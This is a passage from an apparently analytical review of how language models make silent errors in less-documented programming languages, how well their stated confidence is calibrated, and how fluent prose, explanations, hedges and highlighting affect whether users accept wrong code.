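Haskell's compiler rejected five times as many programs as Java's. Compile errors made up 42% of all Haskell failures, whereas Giagnorio and colleagues found that syntax errors typically cause less than 10% of failures in a language like Haskell. The two studies used different models and problems, but the difference suggests that many of the rejected Haskell programs had correct syntax and failed another check, such as the type check. Giagnorio and colleagues would have counted these failures as semantic errors, although any user who compiled the code would see them.

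Still, about a third of the programs in Haskell, OCaml and Scala compiled and then failed a test. That figure may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o wrote many of the tests, and a test with a wrong expected answer would fail correct programs in every language. Lang and colleagues tested only languages with a type checker, so the results can't show how many errors would have gone unreported without one.

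JavaScript and TypeScript come closer to such a comparison, because they differ mainly in their type declarations. DeepSeek-R1 solved 64.6% of Ivanova and colleagues' problems in JavaScript and 58.9% in TypeScript. The type checker may have rejected some programs that would have run correctly, but without a breakdown of the failures, we can't tell how many silent errors it also caught.

The errors that remain in a better model's code can be harder or easier to see, depending on the language. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, compile errors in OCaml fell from 43% of all programs to 14%, while test failures fell only from 43% to 33%, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes got past the compiler. In Haskell, compile errors hardly changed, going from 26% to 24%, while test failures fell from 50% to 33%, so the compiler caught a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

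## Whether a model's confidence falls where its knowledge is thin

Even when an error is silent, the model could warn the user that its confidence in the code is low. Such a warning is useful only if it appears more often in languages where the model makes more mistakes.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

A model's "confidence" can mean the probabilities it gives its tokens, its stated confidence when asked how sure it is (such as "90%" or "fairly sure"), or how certain its explanation of the code sounds. That tone can affect whether readers accept the code. The model generates its stated confidence and its explanation one token at a time, like any other text, so either may not match the probabilities it gave to the code.

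Those probabilities don't measure correctness either. If a model gives `then` a probability of 0.7 after `if n % 2`, and `~=` a probability of 0.3, the likelier token produces the wrong program. A low probability can also be harmless, as when the model divides its probability among `count`, `total` and `result` for a variable name and the program would work with any of them. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that users of some closed models can't see these probabilities.

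Code has hardly any way to show doubt. A writer can put "probably" into an English sentence, but Lua has no weaker form of `if` for a condition that might be wrong. The line `if n % 2 then` looks and runs the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.4. A comment can express doubt, but the interpreter ignores it. A programmer can also add a check such as `assert(count_odd({2}) == 0)`, which would stop the faulty program with an error, but that takes some idea of what might go wrong.

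### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error or the Brier score, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026). To get the expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average over all answers of

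(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence that each of ten programs works, and six of them do. The expected calibration error is 0.30, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% each time, it would be perfectly calibrated on these programs, with an expected calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. The user still couldn't tell from the stated confidence which six work.

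Averaging results over several languages can hide overconfidence in the less-documented ones. For example, a model's confidence might be 75% for every program, while its code is correct 90% of the time in Python and 60% of the time in Racket. With equal numbers of programs in each language, its overall accuracy is 75% and its expected calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is 15 points too high for Racket. Separate results for each language are needed to tell whether confidence falls in less-documented languages.

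### Thirty-seven languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares languages in this way. The title refers to a finding from psychology that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their performance. The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4. The models answered between 90 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about each of 37 programming languages. One question was which data types in Perl have variables that start with a dollar sign.

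With each answer, the model also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers define overconfidence in a language as

overconfidence = perceived performance − actual performance

where actual performance is the share of correct answers and perceived performance is, in the simplest version, the average stated confidence. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
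|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| COBOL | 55% | 80% | 25 points |

This imaginary model is 12 points less confident in COBOL than in Python but 35 points less accurate, so a user who relies on its stated confidence will trust the COBOL answers far too much.

The researchers found this kind of gap in the real models. The models were more overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was close to their accuracy or below it. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 also overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did. The results by language appear in charts, with no table giving the size of each gap.

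The researchers also measured relative confidence. They showed a model two questions at a time and asked which it was more confident of answering. They then used rating systems developed for games, such as the Elo system from chess, to turn these choices into a score for each question, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Relative confidence can rank questions, but subtracting accuracy from it makes little sense. Even if a model answered every question correctly, some question would still get the lowest score, 0, and the average might be about 0.5. The model would then look 50 points underconfident because of the scale. The scale alone may explain the signs of underconfidence that the study reports in the stronger models on this measure.

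### Problems with the correlations

The study supports its charts with several tables of correlations, but most of these don't measure overconfidence as defined above. They use absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which leaves out accuracy. Suppose the imaginary model's relative confidence is 60% in Python and 65% in COBOL. The difference is then 32 points in Python and only 15 in COBOL, even though the model is more overconfident in COBOL.

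The study reports a correlation of 0.775 between this difference and true performance, so the difference tends to grow as models do better. The researchers call the difference "overestimation" and conclude in that passage that it is higher where performance is higher, which contradicts their main finding. More likely, the tables measure how far the two kinds of confidence disagree and provide little evidence for or against the Dunning-Kruger effect.

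One table also gives the same results for languages and for models, down to the last digit of the p-values. The 0.775 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. The table gives its p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong by chance, as about 2 in 100 million. A p-value that small is impossible for six models, which can be ranked in only 720 orders. Even perfect agreement would happen by chance once in 720 times, or once in 360 if a perfect reversal also counts. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation also can't be 0.775, because the nearest possible value is 0.771.

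The p-value fits 37 languages, so the row for languages may be right and the row for models may be a copying mistake. But the same coefficients also appear as the baseline in a comparison that used only eight languages. There, the correlation was 0.921 for models with extra training in one language and 0.831 for models trained on all eight. The researchers conclude that specialization strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the table again uses the difference between the two kinds of confidence.

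Another table relates perceived performance to three popularity rankings of programming languages, with Spearman correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. The researchers read this as greater overconfidence in rarer languages, but perceived performance measures only confidence, and overconfidence also depends on actual performance. The correlations mean the models were more confident in rare languages if rank 1 is the most popular language, but less confident in them, as they should have been, if the ranking runs the other way. The p-values are also much too large for correlations of this size across 37 languages. They would fit about 12 to 20 languages, so the rarest ones are probably missing.

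The study also tests code generation in eight languages, a task closer to what users ask models to do. The researchers describe the effect there as much weaker, although the correlation is 0.734, not far from 0.775. They suggest confidence may be harder to measure for whole programs.

### Flat confidence and regression to the mean

That leaves the charts as the main evidence, and they have a simpler possible explanation than poor self-knowledge in rare languages. Suppose a model states 80% confidence whatever the question. Its overconfidence is then 80% minus its accuracy:

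| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| 30% | 80% | 50 points |

Models are most overconfident where their accuracy is lowest and underconfident where it is highest, which looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect. The pattern arises because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, and confidence stays the same as accuracy changes.

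Chance can add to the pattern through regression to the mean. A language may come last partly because the model happened to get hard questions in it, which makes the model's measured accuracy lower than its true accuracy. If its confidence is closer to the true figure, the model looks overconfident. This matters most for languages with few questions. For a model that is right 70% of the time, chance typically moves the score by about 5 points on Ceylon's 90 questions but only 1.5 points on COBOL's 1,000, which is too little to create a large gap in COBOL. The researchers could have ruled out this effect by using half the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence.

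Psychologists have argued for years about whether the human effect is anything more than this, and the researchers leave the same question open for models. The answer hardly matters to a user. If a model states 80% confidence in every language, that figure is about right for some languages and badly wrong for others, and someone new to a language can't tell which.

The models are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and Mistral 7B and Phi-3 were small even when the study appeared. The results are a reason to check newer models separately for each language, but they can't show how overconfident those models are.

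### Other ways to estimate confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* describes a method that compares a program with other versions of the same code. The method gives higher confidence to the parts that stay the same across versions, so it can flag a particular line as uncertain.

This should work less well for a false carry-over when the model consistently applies the wrong rule. Suppose it writes the odd-number function ten times. If five versions use `if n % 2 then` and five use `if n % 2 ~= 0 then`, the disagreement points to the faulty line. If all ten omit the comparison and differ only in variable names, the faulty condition varies least and so gets the highest confidence. The second case is a realistic concern, because in the tests with swapped operators, several models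 kept to the usual meanings even when the prompt included the new rules.

Another method is a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal representation whether the code is correct. Researchers can also correct a model's raw confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a curve relating that confidence to the share of answers that were right. However, a single curve won't work for all languages. If a raw confidence of 90% corresponds to 85% accuracy in Python but 50% in Racket, a curve fitted mostly to Python will leave the Racket figure far too high. Fitting a separate curve for Racket requires Racket problems with known answers, and these are scarcer too.

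Calibration also depends on what counts as a right answer. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* notes that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, but working code can still be insecure. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) covers models that revise existing code. A model could be well calibrated on one of these tasks and poorly on another.

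### Why training may reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and testing discourage models from declining to answer when they are unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. They prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none, by comparing writing with the task of telling valid statements from errors. Half the statements in that task are valid and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can do the sorting if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. With *V* as the set of valid statements and *E* as the set of plausible errors,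 they show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of the two sets, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003 (ignoring "I don't know" as a valid answer). If a model sorts 20% of the statements wrongly and δ is 0.01, then at least 39% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

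Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from text about other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of them wrong. A function in a rarely used library is similar if its name follows no pattern and only one page mentions it. Lua's treatment of zero is different because it is a general rule that ordinary Lua code illustrates repeatedly. A model that gets it wrong has learned a pattern that doesn't fit, and Kalai and colleagues treat poorly fitting models as a separate source of errors.

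The other part of their argument explains why models go on guessing after later training. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

which is above zero for any chance at all. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know, and developers who train for high scores will tend to produce the guesser.

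Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring. One way is to choose a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth 0. Answering then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0. The two *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 points:

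| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The pass rate in coding tests includes no penalty for wrong answers. If a model replies that it doesn't know how Lua treats the number zero, it scores 0, the same as if it had written a faulty program.

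But the analogy with exam questions is incomplete, because a model can submit a program with a warning about one of its lines, and the tests will give it the same score with or without the warning. Such scoring can explain why a model writes a program instead of declining, but not why it leaves out the warning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case against scoring that favors guesses over "I don't know", and also offers a possible explanation for the missing warning. It argues that models learn to sound confident and fluent because that goes along with higher rewards, and that using other language models as graders makes the problem worse.

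A penalty also works only as well as the model estimates its chances of being right. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance that `if n % 2 then` is correct. The estimated value of answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points, so the model will answer. If such answers are right only 10% of the time, the true expected value is −2.60 points. Penalties during training could make the model less confident, but only if the training problems include enough Lua programs that depend on the rule.

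A model that declines to answer may also withhold correct code. On the hard Racket problems from Giagnorio and colleagues, o3-mini was right 52% of the time. If its confidence had been 52% on every problem, a threshold of 0.75 would have made it decline them all, including the half it could solve. A program with an even chance of working is often useful to someone who can test it. Someone who can't spot a silent error needs a higher threshold, so one scoring rule can't suit both.

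### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version included the rule "Express uncertainty" only as a guideline and ranked avoiding factual and reasoning errors a level higher. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also by thezvi, explains that guidelines are weak defaults that context can override. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

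In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. In October, it reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

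Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists being calibrated as one part of honesty. It states that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and that it "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The constitution also warns against unnecessary disclaimers and caveats, which make Claude more annoying and less useful. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

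These aims are compatible, since a caveat on every answer wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. But both companies ask models to report the doubt they have. A model that is wrongly confident that zero counts as false in Lua can follow either document and still present the wrong function without warning. If it does have some doubt, the most useful warning is a specific one, such as a comment beside `if n % 2 then` saying that the line works only if Lua treats 0 as false, which even a user who has never seen Lua could check in the manual.

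## How the presentation of an answer leads users to accept it

A warning is useful only if the user acts on it, and users also notice how well an answer reads, how long it is and whether it comes with an explanation. Researchers have measured how these features affect people's willingness to accept answers, including wrong ones. Some experiments involved code in Python, C, JavaScript and other familiar languages, and others used trivia or medical questions. None used a less-documented language, so any conclusion drawn from them about Lua or Racket is an inference.

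### Fluent prose

ChatGPT's early answers to programming questions were well written but often wrong, and Stack Overflow banned them from its site. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University gave 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and other sources such as documentation. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% wordier than necessary.

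These figures describe a model that is now several generations old. The breakdown by popularity, measured by how often people had viewed the question, is more useful here:

| Questions | Answers with an error | Comprehensive answers | Wordy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 45% | 64% | 84% |
| Average | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| Unpopular | 58% | 66% | 72% |

An answer counted as comprehensive if it addressed every part of the question and offered a complete solution. ChatGPT made more errors on questions that fewer people had viewed, probably because its training text covered those topics less. But its answers to those questions looked just as comprehensive, so readers couldn't have used comprehensiveness to tell which topics it was less reliable on.

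Twelve people, eleven students and one software engineer, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions: three about JavaScript, two about HTML/CSS and one each about C++, PHP and Python. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They still overlooked the errors in wrong answers 39% of the time.

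Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% is less striking given that about 63% of all the ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong. It also seems to mean 17 out of 22 answers, but 22 of the study's 56 comparisons would be a preference rate of 39%, which an earlier version of the paper reported. The final version gives 35% for preference and 39% for overlooked errors, so a citation of "39%" from this study could refer to either measure.

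When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 participants mentioned logical, insightful explanations and complete, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors. With so few participants, they could have detected only a strong relationship. Four participants preferred ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

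On average, the study's participants rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and they could tell which was which about 81% of the time. The study can't isolate the effect of fluent prose, because ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in tone, length, structure and accuracy at once.

### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a model's answer. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the main experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short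 ones had 24 to 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But the longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone guessing would rate a right answer above a wrong one 50% of the time. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

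The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers at 75% to 78%. In a separate experiment with 122 people, readers of the models' ordinary explanations did much worse, at 59% or 60%. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

A long explanation also contains more reasons than a short one, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to the number of words or to the content. Either way, if a model adds two paragraphs about how its Lua function works, the reader will probably trust the function more, even if it counts incorrectly.

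### Explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the effect of including an explanation with an answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers from an invented model called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each appeared with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

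Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. For code, the equivalent of a source would be a link to the Lua manual page on conditions.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is weaker because the contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

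Users are also unlikely to notice a false carry-over by looking for contradictions. A model might explain the odd-number function by saying that `n % 2` is 0 for even numbers, so the condition fails and the loop skips them. This explanation is consistent with itself and with the code, and its only error is assuming that zero counts as false, as it does in Python.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking factual claims were less confident with only a model's explanation than with retrieved passages. With either aid or both, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgment was wrong.

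An explanation does not necessarily help someone fix a program. Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, asked 106 students to repair six faulty C programs. For each program, they saw either the compiler's error message, an explanation of the error by GPT-4, or one by a human expert. GPT-4's explanations led to faster repairs than the compiler's messages in only one of the six tasks. The expert's explanations worked better than both.

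### Judging a line that checks the code

An assertion is a line that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. A user who can't read a whole program might instead ask the model for assertions that describe what the program should do, check those few lines, and run the program to see whether any assertion fails. This only works if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

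Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell if an assertion written by a language model is correct. They recruited 86 people who could read Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw a set of short Python functions, usually ten, each with a description and an assertion about its result. Participants were told to assume that the function was right and to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study.

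One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without duplicates. Here are the two assertions about it, with the variable names changed:

```python
# Correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

# Incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The first checks that every item in the result is in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates. The second builds its own list of shared items and compares it with the result, but it keeps any duplicates from the first list:

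| `a` | `b` | Right result | First assertion | Second assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 1 | Passes | Stops the program |

In the second row, the incorrect assertion checks for 1, 1, so it fails on the right result. Neither of the two examples in the function's description has a duplicate in the first list, so trying them wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing the faulty odd-number function only on 1, 3, 5 wouldn't reveal its fault either.

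An assertion is "correct" here if it never fails on a right result, but it can still miss errors in a program. The first assertion, for example, also passes when the result is empty even though the lists share items.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly, with averages between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5. Experience with Python or with language models didn't predict who judged the assertions more accurately.

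The averages hide large differences between functions. These four are among the five that Kaufman and Murali chose for follow-up interviews, mostly because they were extreme:

| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the items two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a limit | 77% | 82% |
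| Checks whether two strings of parentheses can form a balanced one | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether three whole numbers include the sum of the other two | 82% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about 14 judgments. Still, participants accepted nearly every assertion about shared items and rejected most of those about parentheses, and correctness made almost no difference in either case. They seem to have reacted to how plausible the assertions looked. They did much better with the assertions about three whole numbers, where the incorrect one left out the requirement that the numbers be whole. A reader can notice that omission by comparing the assertion with the description.

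The experiment also tested explanations by adding a plain English comment to some assertions. The comment could be accurate, wrong, stricter than the assertion or less strict. For the shared items, a less strict comment mentioned that the result is sorted but not that it has no duplicates. Kaufman and Murali had preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgment compared with no comment.

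Less strict comments may have done harm. Participants correctly judged 54% of the assertions with these comments, compared with 63% of those with no comment, though the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. The statistically significant difference in accuracy was between less strict and accurate comments, but it could still be chance, because the p-value was 0.037 with no correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger. Average confidence was 4.25 with a less strict comment and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005). An incomplete explanation apparently made people feel they understood the assertion better without helping them judge it.

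The experiment didn't include assertions by human programmers, so it can't show whether people accept wrong lines more readily because a model wrote them. The setting should also have made wrong lines easier to spot, since the functions were short and in a language all the participants could read.

### Hedging

The previous experiments left the model's tone alone or varied it along with other features. A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how many people relied on an answer after different introductions:

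| Introduction | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences fit with an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure".

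A hedge would be useless if it made people reject every answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of hedges on right and wrong answers separately. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, and everyone could search the web. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like").

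People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 68% right, which was not a significant improvement over no hedges. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74%, but this is less surprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Because the questions had only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures also show how often people accepted the AI's answer:

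| Group and type of answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI answers shown, same choice anyway | 77.9% | 35.3% |

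Hedging made people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the effect was larger for wrong ones. Acceptance fell by 3 points for right answers and about 8 for wrong ones in the first-person group, and by about 12 and 15 points in the impersonal group. People still accepted roughly half of the hedged wrong answers, though only 35% would have chosen the same answers without the AI.

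The first-person hedges may also have made participants less likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge. The group shown these hedges accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Perhaps seeing hedges on some answers makes people more careful in general. This comparison wasn't part of the planned analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

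Whether random hedging helps overall depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right with probability *p*, a first-person hedge changes the user's accuracy by about

−3.0 × *p* + 8.4 × (1 − *p*)

percentage points. This is zero when *p* is 0.74, so a hedge on every answer should help users of a less accurate model and harm users of a more accurate one. On the hard problems from Giagnorio and colleagues, o3-mini was right 52% of the time in Racket and 89% in Python. Hedging every answer would then raise accuracy by 2.5 points in Racket and lower it by 1.7 points in Python. The calculation only illustrates the trade-off, since people may react differently to code than to medical answers, and would probably start to ignore a hedge that appeared every time.

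Hedges should work better if the model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. People's ratings then separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. But on the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers didn't become more accurate.

One reason may be that Kim's participants could look things up, and reported more web searches when an answer had a first-person hedge, while Steyvers's participants had only their own knowledge and the model's answer. The number of options matters too. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but rejecting one of four options leaves three. When Steyvers's participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right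 on 39% of those questions.

A user who rejects a doubtful Lua function still doesn't have a correct one, so a hedge from the model is useful mainly to someone who can test the function or look up the relevant Lua rule.

### Highlighting doubtful code

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which line to check. A code editor could instead highlight the doubtful parts, as a spell checker underlines words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested highlighting either the tokens to which the model had given a low probability or the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

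Thirty employees of a large technology company each repaired three faulty Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. One program had no highlighting, and the other two each had a different kind. Participants had up to ten minutes per program and could run a set of tests at any time.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
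| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. Participants finished faster with the other kind of highlighting than with low-probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real improvement, because it had 30 participants and most of them ran out of time in two of the three conditions.

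The more successful highlights also had an unrealistic advantage, because they were based on other programmers' repairs, which a code editor would not have for a new program. To find out which tokens programmers were likely to change, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers repair faulty programs, including these three, with tests to guide them. They then highlighted whatever at least four out of six people had changed. The highlights therefore show what a very good detector could achieve.

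One of the three programs is especially relevant to less-documented languages. The task was to write a Python function that checks whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex wrote most of it in Ruby, with `end` after each block and `false` without a capital letter. Highlighting low-probability tokens marked neither mistake, probably because `end` is a very likely next token once a model has started to write Ruby.

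Those mistakes would at least have stopped the program with an error message. With a silent error, the user might have only the highlights to go on, and these can be misleading. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a follow-up to Kim's hedging experiment. It had 192 participants and used eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Instead of hedges, participants saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words, which was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A control group saw none of these.

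Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram also did fewer checks of their own, such as web searches. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in both their graphics and their methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which caused the differences in the results.

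Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's own confidence estimates, which were often too high for wrong answers. In the odd-number function, shading based on these estimates might mark a harmless variable name instead of the faulty condition, leading the user to check the wrong part of the code.

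## Why users who do not know the language miss the mistake

Someone who gets a Lua function from a chatbot can check it by reading the code, running it, writing tests, consulting the manual or asking the chatbot to explain it. Most of these checks require some knowledge of Lua, and people often turn to a model because they lack it. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a survey of 131 software professionals, one respondent describes using AI when "not completely familiar with the programming language".

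### How researchers check generated code

Scientists are useful to study here because many program in several languages and know some of them poorly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed part of a survey from July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 could be classified. Nearly all respondents came from the United States, mostly from universities, and their median programming experience was six years.

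The table lists most of the checks that respondents mentioned. The last column, which is not from the study, applies each check to the faulty Lua function that counts every number in a list instead of only the odd ones.

| Check | Accounts that mention it | Would it reveal the mistake to someone who knows only Python? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | Not by itself, because no error message appears |
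| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Only if the person knows the right count |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | Probably not |
| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% | Only if the wrong count stands out |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% | Only if the count is implausible |
| Documentation or another reference | 8.9% | Yes, if the person looks up conditions |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | Yes, if the list contains an even number |
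| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% | Not if the explanation assumes Python's rule |
| Automated tests | 2.8% | Yes, if a test includes an even number |
| Asking another person | 2.0% | Yes, if that person knows Lua |

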